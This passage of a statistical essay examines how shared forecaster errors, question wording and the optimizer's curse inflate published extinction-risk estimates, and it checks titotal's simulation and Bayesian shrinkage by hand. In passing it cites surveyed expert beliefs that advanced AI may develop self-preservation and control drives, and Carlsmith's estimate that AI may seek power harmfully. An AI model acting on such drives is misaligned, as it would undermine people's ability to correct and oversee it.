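- error in one person's estimate = √(σ_shared² + σ_own²)
- error in the average of n people's estimates = √(σ_shared² + σ_own²/n), if their readings of the question balance out

Suppose the shared error is 1 order of magnitude, each person's own error is 0.3, and everyone understands the question in the same way. Forecasters will typically differ from their average by a factor of two, but the average will typically be wrong by a factor of ten, and asking more people would not reduce that error. If the shared error is instead 0.2, each person's own error is 0.3 and the wording effect is 1, the spread is about 1.04 orders of magnitude, but the error in one person's estimate is only 0.36.

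An error that forecasters share about one threat can change the order of the list, unlike an error that raises every estimate. If they all overestimate the risk from AI in particular, AI moves up.

Kauk's survey of language models is an extreme case where agreement is a poor measure of error. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. According to Kauk, the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. If the models' answers were independent and unbiased, 241 of them would be enough to estimate the true probability to within about 0.6 percentage points.

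Kauk says that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, as well as choices that developers made when aligning them. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5, possibly because they shared more training data. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, with a typical model giving about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. Kauk's data cannot show whether this difference reflects better judgement or only different training.

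People can share errors for similar reasons. About 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster tended to see future AI systems as tools without goals of their own that humans could always switch off, and to think that others overstate the risks. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. If everyone in each cluster relies on the same picture of AI, a hundred answers may contain little more independent information than two.

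Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. They may not have encountered the arguments, which would make their estimates less reliable. It could equally be that people who are already worried are more likely to learn the vocabulary. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so we cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right.

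#### What the tournament's early results show

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, so researchers can look for shared errors directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Rapid progress in language models could explain all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than four independent ones.

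Both groups also made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. In these cases, the disagreement between the groups was little indication that both were wrong in the same direction.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as the formula predicts when people's errors are partly independent. But even the median did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

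The results do not show which group to believe about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between an individual's short-range accuracy and their long-range risk estimates. An expert who foresaw the progress in AI might still be wrong about whether advanced systems would kill everyone.

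The surprise still bears on the superforecasters' estimate for AI. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had given a median of 0.225% in the tournament for extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, their median was 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a comparable extent. Learning that AGI would certainly arrive by then should therefore have raised their estimate about fourfold. To reach Ord's 10%, they would also have had to change their minds about what happens after AGI arrives.

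#### How wording widens the spread

The experts who answered that survey had given a median probability of 2% for extinction by 2100 in the tournament. In the survey, their median for the same date was 6% if AGI arrives by 2070. With the same assumption but an end date of 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The gap between the groups fell from about ninefold to just over twofold as the question included more about timing. Much of their apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is may be about when powerful AI will exist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also distinguishes the overall probability of extinction from the probability once transformative AI has arrived. People who quote someone's p(doom) often don't say which one they mean.

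The answer format may matter even more. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version included examples of very rare events, which probably pulled the answers down. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them may be much smaller, but the organisers did not test this.

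The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares combines several of these effects. The audience's median estimate before the event was 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median on almost the same question. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the extra instruction about unimpeded companies may have raised their answers. They also answered about two and a half years after the researchers.

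After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose to 70%. This exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer twice. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. A novice's estimate may therefore depend heavily on the last argument they heard, and surveying people only once cannot reveal this source of error.

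### Flawed arguments and very small probabilities

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a source of error that matters most for very small estimates. An argument may conclude that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the argument is sound. The authors considered the safety of particle colliders, where physicists had argued that the chance of disaster was extremely small. The full probability of a disaster X is:

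P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument gives a probability of disaster of 1 in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If a well-informed person would put the probability at 1 in 10,000 without the argument, the last part of the formula contributes 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate. A flaw would remove the reason for thinking the disaster was as unlikely as 1 in a billion, without making it likely.

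Grilo's own estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war is about 6 in a trillion per year. The median among the tournament's participants, excluding zeros, was 0.00128% per year. If there is a 1% chance that Grilo's argument contains a serious flaw, and the tournament median is the right figure in that case, the combined risk is about 1 in 8 million per year, some 20,000 times his estimate. For the possibility of a flaw to add no more than his original figure, the chance of one would have to be at most about 1 in 2 million.

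Grilo could fairly object that the tournament median is far too high, since P(X | flawed) is usually a matter of judgement. But even if the fallback figure were a thousand times lower, the combined risk would still be more than 20 times his estimate. Forecasts of exactly zero are even harder to defend because they leave no room for error, though Grilo suspects that the people who gave them meant "astronomically low".

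The same calculation changes large estimates much less. If an argument puts a risk at 10% but has an even chance of being flawed, and the estimate would be 0.1% without it, the combined estimate is about 5%. Allowing for possible flaws can raise a tiny estimate thousands of times over while only halving a large one. The 5% is an average over both cases, so the true value might still be close to 0.1%, and the calculation doesn't support the 10% estimate itself.

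Estimates that multiply several probabilities together can also be much less reliable than any one of those probabilities. Hadshar quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for AI by 2070, which begins with probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%. Multiplying them gives a probability of about 14% that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage. If each probability is 1.5 times too high, the product is about five times too high. If the errors are typically that large but independent, some will cancel, and the product will usually be wrong by a factor of a little over two. Breaking an estimate into steps shows where the uncertainty lies, but it reduces the error only if the steps do not share the same mistake.

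In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found no single best method, since each had strengths for different purposes. They were more critical of how often researchers cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ways of producing similar results exist. An estimate's error spread should therefore depend on how its author produced it, and readers can learn little about its quality from a label such as "model" or "survey".

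### Assigning an error spread to each threat

No formula can turn this evidence into an exact σ, but an analyst can make the judgement in steps that other people can check:

1. Fix the outcome and end date, and convert or discard estimates that answer a different question.
2. Divide the estimate into stages, such as how often a disaster begins and how likely it is to cause extinction, and assign each stage an error spread. For independent errors, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors that always run in the same direction add up directly.
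3. Compare the total with the disagreement among forecasters. If they disagree much more, find out whether they read the question differently, lacked information or knew of a stage that the analysis omits.
4. Add an allowance for shared error. It should be larger when forecasters learned from one another and when no observation tests the stage that matters most.
5. Check whose estimate the ranking uses. A large group's median contains mostly shared error, while one person's estimate also contains their own.
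6. For a very small estimate, calculate what a flaw in the argument would add.
7. State a range for σ, and carry both ends through any later correction.

For an asteroid impact, telescope surveys and crater counts constrain the first stage, the rate of large impacts. An analyst might give that rate an error spread of 0.2, which means a typical error of a factor of 1.6. Whether a given impact would end civilisation or kill everyone is much harder to judge, so that stage might have a spread of 0.6, or a factor of four. The combined spread is √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that good data on how often impacts happen does not remove the uncertainty about their consequences.

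This is much less than the spread of 1.5 among the tournament's forecasts for natural hazards, but that spread probably overstates the error. The 95th-percentile forecast implied an extinction risk of 0.0129% per year. If natural hazards had been that dangerous for the past 200,000 years, humanity would have had less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of surviving until now. Observer selection weakens the evidence from survival, but it does not affect telescope surveys of the asteroids now in orbit. An astronomer's estimate of impact risk can therefore be much more reliable than the disagreement among general forecasters suggests.

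For AI, no stage has comparable data. Benchmarks show how quickly systems are improving, and experiments can reveal dangerous behaviour, but neither measures how often a society with superhuman AI loses control of it. The tournament's spread was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If different readings of the question contributed 0.5, each person's own error is √(1.7² − 0.5²), or about 1.6. The two groups' medians were 0.9 apart, and the groups could also have shared mistakes, so a shared error of 1 to 1.5 seems reasonable. On these assumptions, σ is about 1 to 1.5 for the median of the whole group and about 2 for a typical participant's estimate.

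Published estimates for AI range from Carlsmith's 5% down to Fodor's 0.0005%, which Hadshar also lists. Someone who finds the arguments about AI convincing could defend a smaller σ by saying that some of these estimates come from people who have not understood the arguments, just as some estimates for natural hazards come from people who do not know the data. The comparison is only partly fair, because evidence that sceptics also accept can rule out the highest forecasts for natural hazards, but no such evidence yet rules out either end of the range for AI.

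Errors in the AI estimates are also asymmetric, which a single σ doesn't capture. An estimate of 10% can be too low by at most a factor of ten, because no probability exceeds 100%, but it could be too high by a factor of a thousand. Treating the errors as symmetrical around 10% with σ = 2 would imply about a 30% chance that the true value is above 100%. For estimates this high, it is better to set separate spreads above and below the estimate, or to work with the odds, p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit.

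## Measuring the inflation by simulation

Nobody can directly measure how far the top estimate on a published list overshoots. In a simulation, however, one can invent a list of threats, set their true probabilities, add errors, and compare the highest estimate with the true probability of that threat. titotal did this in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (June 2026). With his default settings, the highest estimate was typically about 60,000 times too high, and in his summary he gives the factor as 50,000 or more.

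The post has not been peer reviewed or independently replicated. titotal says he is not an expert on the subject and asks readers not to trust him blindly. In July 2026, Gelman praised titotal's earlier introduction to the optimizer's curse but did not discuss the threat model. However, the model is simple enough to check by direct calculation.

### How the model works

The model covers human extinction only. Each run has four steps:

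1. The program draws true probabilities for 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which values ten times larger are always rarer by the same factor.
2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error to produce an estimate, and rounds any estimate above 100% down to 100%.
3. It selects the threat with the highest estimate.
4. It divides that estimate by the threat's true probability, which gives the inflation.

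The program repeats these steps several thousand times, and titotal reports the median inflation.

The power law has two settings. The exponent α controls how quickly threats become rarer as they become more dangerous, and the floor is the lowest true probability a threat can have. The chance that a threat's true probability exceeds p is:

(floor / p)^(α − 1)

titotal sets α at 2 and the floor at 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million, on the assumption that evaluators dismiss anything less likely. One threat in ten then has a true probability above 1 in a million, one in a hundred is above 1 in 100,000, and only one in 100,000 is above 1%.

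For each threat, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the true probability to p = 10⁻⁷/u. To make the estimate, it draws z from a standard normal distribution and multiplies p by 10^(σz). titotal sets σ at 2, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. For example, if u is 0.2 and z is 2, the true probability is 5 in 10 million and the estimate is 0.5%, which is 10,000 times too high.

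titotal had reasons for each setting. Power laws in nature usually have an α between 2 and 3, and he chose 2 because it produces more of the dangerous threats. He took σ from the spread of answers in surveys of experts and forecasters, and counted dismissed threats to reach 100. He chose the floor so that the top estimates would look like published ones.

In the run he describes in detail, the highest estimate was 6.64%, more than 300,000 times the threat's true probability of 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the top-ranked threat typically looked like a 1 in 100 risk when its true probability was around 1 in a million.

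### Checking the result by hand

If all the threats had the same true probability, the typical inflation would be 10 to the power of σ times the expected maximum of that many normal draws (1.54 for 10 threats, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000). With σ at 2, this gives:

| Threats compared | Inflation if all true probabilities are equal | titotal's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | about 1,000 |
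| 100 | 100,000 | 60,000 to 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 million | about 1 million |

The middle row shows a range because titotal rounds the figure differently in two places. He gives 60,000 for the main run and about 100,000 when he compares lists of different lengths. A direct calculation from his settings, without simulation, gives 62,000.

The simulated inflation is close to what it would be if all the threats were equally probable, because their true probabilities vary little compared with the errors in the estimates. With α at 2, the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude, while the errors have one of 2. Since variance is the square of standard deviation, the true differences account for less than 5% of the variance in the estimates.

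This is also why a longer list hardly helps the evaluator. Going from 10 threats to 1,000 raises the highest estimate more than a thousandfold, but the true probability of the top-ranked threat typically rises only from about 3 in 10 million to 6 in 10 million.

titotal concludes that the inflation is roughly proportional to the number of threats. This works as a rough description of his three results, but it is not a general rule. In the equal-probability case, the first tenfold increase in the number of threats multiplies the inflation by almost 90, and the second by about 30. The multiplier keeps falling as the list grows, because extreme draws from a bell curve become rare very quickly.

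### Varying the errors and the power law

titotal found that σ matters most, and suggests that each extra order of magnitude of error multiplies the inflation by about a hundred. Changing α from 2 to 4 made little difference, since the true probabilities were already close together. Lowering α to 1.5 spreads them out and reduced the inflation noticeably.

An α of 1 or less would not give a proper probability distribution, because the total weight of very dangerous threats would be infinite. titotal mentions runs with an α of 0.5 and 0.3, but he had listed 1.5 as a setting shortly before. The two numbers are therefore probably values of α − 1, which would make α 1.5 and 1.3.

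He mostly varied one setting at a time, but the settings interact. The next table gives the typical inflation for 100 threats, calculated directly from his assumptions:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 14 | 300 | 9,500 |
| α = 2 | 100 | 2,800 | 62,000 |
| All true probabilities equal | 320 | 5,800 | 100,000 |

The factor of 50,000 therefore applies only to one extreme combination of parameters in the table. For the median of a large group, where σ is more likely to be 1 to 1.5, the model gives an inflation factor between 14 and 2,800, depending on α and σ. With only 10 threats, α = 2 and σ = 1, the factor falls to about 23.

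All of these factors are still large enough to matter. A funder who divided a 3% estimate by 14 would get about 0.2%, but dividing it by 2,800 would give about 0.001%. The simulation can't show which factor is right, because the difference comes entirely from inputs that nobody has measured.

### What the model implies for an estimate of 1%

A reader with a published estimate in hand wants to know what the true value probably is, and the model can answer that too. Suppose that the estimate is 1%, that σ is 2, and that the other settings are titotal's. Let x be the number of orders of magnitude by which the true probability exceeds the floor, and s the same for the estimate. An estimate of 1% is 100,000 times the floor of 10⁻⁷, so s = 5. The weight of each possible true value is:

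weight(x) ∝ 10^(−(α−1)x) × exp(−(x − s)² / (2σ²))

The first factor makes dangerous threats rarer. The second makes true values far from the estimate less plausible, because they would require a larger error. Multiplying the two produces another bell curve with the same spread, moved down to a new centre:

centre = s − 2.303 × (α − 1) × σ² = 5 − 9.21 = −4.21

The number 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. The curve's centre, −4.21, is more than four orders of magnitude below the floor, and the model allows no threats there. Only the part of the curve above zero counts, about 1.8% of the whole. The median of that part is x = 0.54, because 0.9% of the whole curve lies above that point. Since 10 to the power 0.54 is about 3.4, the corrected median is 3.4 times the floor, or about 3 in 10 million.

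The corrected mean is the sum of each true probability times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. With α at 2, a threat ten times as dangerous is ten times as rare, so the multiplication exactly cancels the first factor in each weight. This leaves the second factor, a bell curve centred on the original estimate of 1%. About 83.5% of that curve lies between the floor and 100%. Dividing 0.835 by the sum of the original weights, 0.0071 on the same scale, gives a mean of about 118 times the floor, or 1.2 in 100,000.

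The next table compares this with a floor of 10⁻⁴, leaving everything else unchanged:

| Floor | Corrected median | Corrected mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 in 10 million | 1.2 in 100,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 5 |

Raising the floor a thousandfold raises the corrected median about 650 times, but the estimate itself has little influence. With the lower floor, raising the estimate a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, would raise the corrected median only from 2.3 in 10 million to 3.4 in 10 million. Both medians are little more than the floor that titotal assumed.

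titotal writes that the floor generally has no effect on the size of the curse, and in the simulation he is right. If he raises the floor tenfold, every true probability and every estimate rises tenfold, so the ratio between them stays the same, at least until estimates start to reach 100%. But a reader who applies the model to a published estimate cannot move the estimate along with the floor. For that reader, the floor nearly determines the corrected median.

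The choice between the median and the mean matters almost as much. With the lower floor, an estimate of 1% is about 29,000 times the corrected median but about 850 times the corrected mean. With the higher floor, it is 44 times the median and 9 times the mean. The mean is higher because of a small chance that the estimate was about right. With the lower floor, the chance that the true probability exceeds 1% is about 1 in 8,500, but those cases account for about two-fifths of the mean.

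The median is a typical value of the true probability. Someone who wants a single probability of extinction needs the mean, which is the average of the possible true values weighted by plausibility. By reporting medians, titotal makes the inflation look much larger than it would to someone calculating expected losses.

The formula for the centre also limits the inflation. It puts the centre of the bell curve 2.303 × (α − 1) × σ² orders of magnitude below the estimate, and cutting off everything below the floor can only raise the average. The average inflation on the logarithmic scale therefore cannot exceed that distance, however many threats an evaluator considers. With α at 1.5 and σ at 1, the limit is 1.15 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 14, and 100 threats are enough to reach it. With titotal's settings, the limit is more than nine orders of magnitude, which is too high to have any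 practical effect.

### When some threats are more uncertain than others

In another set of runs, titotal split the 100 threats into 50 "grounded" threats with an error spread of 1 and 50 "speculative" threats with a spread of 2. He drew the true probabilities of both groups from the same power law. In the median case, the highest speculative estimate was 175 times the highest grounded one. But the grounded threat with the highest estimate was actually about 4 times as dangerous as the speculative threat with the highest estimate.

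A direct calculation confirms the reversal but gives somewhat smaller gaps, about 110 and 3. A commenter asked why the top threats in the two groups differed in true danger when the groups did not. titotal replied that the ranking contains useful information about the grounded threats, so the one with the highest estimate tends to be more dangerous than most, while choosing the top speculative threat is closer to choosing at random.

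titotal compares the 175 with Ord's figures, which put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Someone who shared those figures but considered the AI estimate much more uncertain could, he argues, reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat. He does not claim that Ord should conclude this.

The comparison is loose, since 175 is the ratio between the winners of two groups of fifty, while Ord was comparing two particular threats. The reversal also depends on speculative and grounded threats being equally dangerous on average. Good data can just as easily establish that a threat is small. titotal made a similar point in his introduction to the curse, observing that a person can be extremely certain that buying an Xbox will save no lives. That certainty is no reason to prefer the Xbox to an uncertain but promising charity.

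### Correlated errors and heavy tails

The threat model treats every error as independent. titotal had already tested correlated errors in March 2026, in experiments with imaginary charities. The basic version kept the 30 charities and the spread of true effects from his introduction, but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 50 to 200 lives saved per million dollars. The estimate for the top charity was then typically too high by about 350 lives per million dollars.

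To correlate the errors, he split each one into a shared part, identical for every charity, and a separate part:

error = F × shared part + (1 − F) × separate part

As F rose from 0 to 1, the inflation fell to nothing and the true effect of the selected charity rose.

This experiment somewhat exaggerates the benefit of correlation, because mixing the two parts also reduces the total error, to about 71% of its original spread at F = ½. A fairer test for the threat model keeps σ at 2 and makes half of the error variance common to all threats. The part of the error that can change the ranking then has a spread of about 1.4, and the typical inflation drops from 62,000 to about 1,600. titotal acknowledges that leaving out correlation probably makes the curse look worse than it is.

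Correlation between the true values has the opposite effect. As the charities became more alike, ranking them became less useful, and the curse grew.

In another experiment, titotal replaced the bell curve of true effects with heavier-tailed distributions, in which a few options are far better than all the others. The inflation shrank, and with the heaviest tails it almost disappeared, because the best option was so far ahead of the rest. Skewing the distribution to the right made little difference, because the curse depends mostly on the shape at the very top. Heavy tails in the errors, unlike those in the true effects, make the curse worse, as titotal explained in his introduction.

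titotal uses this result to defend the power law in the threat model. A power law has a heavy tail, so he argues that a different distribution of true probabilities would probably make the inflation larger. The argument works when errors add to the true value, as they did for the charities. In the threat model, however, errors multiply it, so the comparison has to be made in orders of magnitude. On that scale, titotal's power law is narrow, with a standard deviation less than a quarter of the error spread.

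The inflation also could not be much larger. The error in the winning estimate cannot exceed the largest error on the list, so with σ at 2 and 100 threats, the typical inflation cannot exceed a factor of about 100,000 under any distribution of true probabilities. titotal's figure is more than half of that. A wider distribution of true probabilities could make the inflation much smaller. If they followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a spread of two orders of magnitude, equal to the error spread, the typical inflation would be a factor of about 3,500.

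### Biased estimators

Some people suspect that threat evaluators are pessimists, while others think they underestimate unfamiliar dangers. titotal tested both possibilities by making the evaluator overestimate or underestimate every threat by an average factor of 1,000. Neither bias changed which threat ranked first. Even with the bias toward underestimating, the top estimate was more than ten times too high.

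These results follow from arithmetic. The bias multiplies or divides the usual inflation of 60,000 by 1,000, so the typical result should be about 60 million or about 60. titotal mentions an overestimate of 100 billion for the pessimistic evaluator, but a thousandfold bias could not produce that in a typical run.

The charity experiments gave a similar result on an ordinary scale. To cancel the curse, titotal had to make the evaluator underestimate charities by an average of 350 lives per million dollars, although even the best charity saved only about 200. Such an evaluator would underestimate a given charity about 95% of the time, but its estimate for the top-ranked charity would be right on average. A moderately cautious evaluator would still overestimate that charity on average.

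By changing several settings at once, titotal could produce almost any answer. With a low α, only 10 threats, σ at 1 and a strong optimistic bias, the top estimate was too low. The optimistic bias caused this, since selection alone cannot push the typical error below zero. If α was 1.3, the top estimate would have been about five times too high without the optimistic bias.

At the other extreme, he reports a trillionfold inflation with 1,000 threats, σ at 3 and α at 3. Even if all the true probabilities were equal, these settings would inflate the estimate only about 5 billion times, so the run probably included the pessimistic bias as well. A trillionfold inflation also requires a floor on the true probabilities far below 1 in 10 million. No estimate can exceed 100%, so the estimate for a threat with a true probability of 1 in 10 million or more can be at most 10 million times too high.

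### Objections to the model

titotal considers the lack of validation a key weakness. Repeating the simulation only shows more precisely what follows from its assumptions. He suggests a partial test, in which a research group would rank quantities whose true values someone else already knows. This could show how much inflation a group's methods produce, but the group might make much larger errors about human extinction than about anything with a known answer.

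He answers readers who distrust the model for lacking data by pointing out that estimates of existential risk lack data too. This is a fair answer to someone who accepts those estimates uncritically, but it doesn't support the factor of 50,000, and a reader can consistently reject both that factor and the estimates.

titotal names the power law as the most likely source of error if his argument turns out to be wrong. He borrowed it from data on the sizes of events within a single hazard. Physics World's *Global terrorism follows a power law*, for example, reports that Aaron Clauset and Maxwell Young found one in the numbers of people killed or injured in more than 19,900 terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2004. Their result describes how much rarer large attacks are than small ones. It gives no reason to expect the same pattern when someone compares the total risk from terrorism with the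 total risk from asteroids or AI.

Even within one hazard, the exponent depends on what researchers measure. For the same asteroids, α is about 3.3 for diameter and about 1.8 for impact energy. Such data do not indicate which exponent would apply to a probability of extinction.

Power laws can also fail at the extremes. *Can a war cause human extinction once again not on priors* discusses a power law for war deaths that gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of a war killing at least 8 billion people. It argues that such extrapolations often greatly overestimate the risk of the largest events, because beyond some size their frequency falls faster than a power law predicts. If the same were true across threats, highly dangerous ones would be even rarer than titotal assumes. That would raise the inflation by less than a factor of two, since the errors already account for most of the inflation.

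Other critics think the true probabilities should vary much more. One commenter on the post, dan.pandori, objected that titotal's true probabilities cover only about two orders of magnitude while the error estimates cover about eight, and said these choices fully explain the result. The hand calculation supports much of this criticism. Another commenter, Clara Torres Latorre, pointed out that evaluating more threats would widen the range of true values but also create more opportunities for large errors.

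titotal replied with new runs in which both α and σ were 1.5. In one run, the true probabilities covered seven orders of magnitude, and the median inflation across many runs was still more than 100. So the curse survives the objection, but the revised inflation is hundreds of times smaller than the original. dan.pandori conceded that his own case for smaller errors was very weak and rested largely on the feeling that the model's results were silly.

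Jack_S objects that the model practically rules out high-probability threats by assumption. With titotal's settings, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that one is above 10% is about 1 in 10,000. In this model, a person who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction is therefore almost certainly wrong before anyone examines their reasons. titotal's conclusion that such estimates are much too high comes partly from the errors in the estimates and partly from this assumption.

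The model's floor can be raised to 10⁻⁴ and still be compatible with published rankings if the list of threats is shorter. With 10 threats, the highest estimate is 10% or lower in about a third of runs. With titotal's original settings, it is 10% or higher in about 30% of runs. A defender of the model could object to raising the floor with 100 threats and σ at 2, because at least one estimate would then reach 100% in about 98% of runs, which doesn't match published rankings.

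A ranking topped by a 10% estimate, like Ord's, is therefore unsurprising in either version. The corrected median for that estimate is about 4 in 10 million in one version and 2.5 in 10,000 in the other, a difference of nearly 600 times. The top estimate alone gives little help in choosing between them.

Jack_S also complains that the model has no process for learning from evidence. titotal replies that debate and research are unlikely to remove errors of this size, because no experiment directly tests the probability of extinction. titotal adds that even if discussion reduced a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the result would still be 500 times too high. This argument assumes the error was that large. At the lower end of the table, where the inflation is 14-fold, a much smaller improvement would remove most of it.

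titotal argues that we can cut an estimate by orders of magnitude without studying the threat further, because coming first is itself new information, as winning is for a bidder in an auction. This is a good reason to expect some inflation when all we know is that a threat came first. But if the errors are independent, the rank adds nothing once we also know the estimate and the spread of its error. The calculation for an estimate of 1% did not use the number of competing threats. The correction depends on how common dangerous threats were assumed to be before anyone made an estimate, so it would be the same for a threat that came fiftieth or for the only threat studied.

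## Shrinking each estimate toward a prior

The calculation for an estimate of 1% in titotal's model is one case of a general method. An analyst starts from a prior, the distribution of plausible true values before the estimate comes in, and moves part of the way toward the estimate. Smith and Winkler proposed this correction in the same paper that named the optimizer's curse. The arithmetic is uncontroversial, and nearly all of the dispute is about where the prior should come from.

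### Deriving the correction

Call a threat's true value μ and its estimate V. Smith and Winkler's correction has a simple form when two bell curves describe what the analyst knows:

- Before the estimate comes in, the plausible values of μ follow a bell curve with centre m and spread τ.
- For any given μ, the estimate V follows a bell curve centred on μ with spread σ.

Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the weight of each possible true value becomes:

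weight(μ) ∝ exp(−(μ − m)² / (2τ²)) × exp(−(V − μ)² / (2σ²))

The product is another bell curve. It peaks where the pull toward m balances the pull toward V:

(μ − m) / τ² = (V − μ) / σ²

Solving for μ gives the correction:

corrected value = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves the estimate toward the centre of the prior. The shrinkage weight w is the share of the distance between m and V that is left afterwards. It is a half when the errors are as large as the true differences between threats (σ = τ), a fifth when they are twice as large, and a tenth when they are three times as large. The new bell curve has a variance of wσ², so some uncertainty about the true value always remains.

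Smith and Winkler explain why this removes the curse. An unbiased estimate equals the true value on average over the errors an analyst might have made. But an analyst choosing between options knows the estimates but not the true values, so the relevant average is over the true values that could have produced those estimates. The corrected value is that average. Since the choice depends only on the estimates, the true value of the chosen option also equals its corrected value on average, and the expected inflation is zero however many options there were.

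titotal tried the correction on his imaginary charities. In the basic simulation, where the errors were half as large as the true differences, w was 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives became 200. After the correction, the top charity's value was as likely to be too low as too high. For the speculative charities, w was only 0.2. The corrected ranking chose rightly between the best-looking speculative charity and the best-looking grounded one about 75% of the time, where the uncorrected ranking had usually been wrong.

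### Which scale to use

Bell curves on an ordinary scale do not suit small probabilities. If an estimate of 1% had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the curve would put about 31% of its weight below zero. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same estimate is −2, an error of one order of magnitude moves it to −1 or −3, and no error can make the probability negative.

That scale works badly near 50%, where the limit of 100% leaves little room for upward errors. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), avoid this problem. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Raising those odds by one order of magnitude gives a probability of about 91%, and lowering them by one gives about 9%.

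Log-odds also suit Bayesian updating, because a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. Evidence that moves a probability from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and would move 1% to about 8%. On a log scale of probability, the step from 50% to 90% is only about a quarter of an order of magnitude.

The two scales give almost the same values for small probabilities. An estimate of 1% is −2.00 on both, and an estimate of 10% is −1.00 on the log scale and −0.95 on the log-odds scale. The examples below use the log scale.

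### Two threats with the same estimate

Suppose a grounded threat and a speculative threat both have an estimate of 1% (V = −2). The error spread is 0.5 orders of magnitude for the grounded estimate and 1.5 for the speculative one. Both threats have the same prior, centred at 1 in 10,000 (m = −4) with a spread of one order of magnitude (τ = 1).

| | Grounded (σ = 0.5) | Speculative (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
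| Shrinkage weight w | 1/1.25 = 0.80 | 1/3.25 = 0.31 |
| Corrected value, log scale | −4 + 0.80 × 2 = −2.40 | −4 + 0.31 × 2 = −3.38 |
| Corrected median | 0.40% | 0.04% |
| Remaining variance, wσ² | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Corrected mean | 0.68% | 0.26% |

The centre of the bell curve becomes the median when the analyst converts it back to a probability. The mean is higher. For a bell curve on the log scale with variance s²:

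mean = median × exp(2.65 × s²)

The constant 2.65 is half the square of the natural logarithm of 10. The mean is 1.7 times the median for the grounded threat and more than 6 times the median for the speculative one. (A bell curve on the log scale puts a little weight above 100%. Here it is too small to matter, and the later figures leave it out where it is larger.)

The two threats differ almost tenfold by the median but less than threefold by the mean, so the choice between median and mean matters here, as it did in titotal's model. Decisions based on expected losses use the mean because the expected number of catastrophes is the sum of the threats' true probabilities. If 1,000 unrelated threats all had an estimate of 1% and an error spread of 1.5, half of them would have true probabilities below 0.04%. The sum would be about 2.6, but multiplying 1,000 by the median would give only 0.4.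 About 50 of the threats would have true probabilities above 1%, and they would account for some 60% of the expected catastrophes. Someone who can halve the probability of one of the 1,000 threats, without knowing whether it is among the 50, should expect to reduce it by 0.13 percentage points, half the mean of 0.26%.

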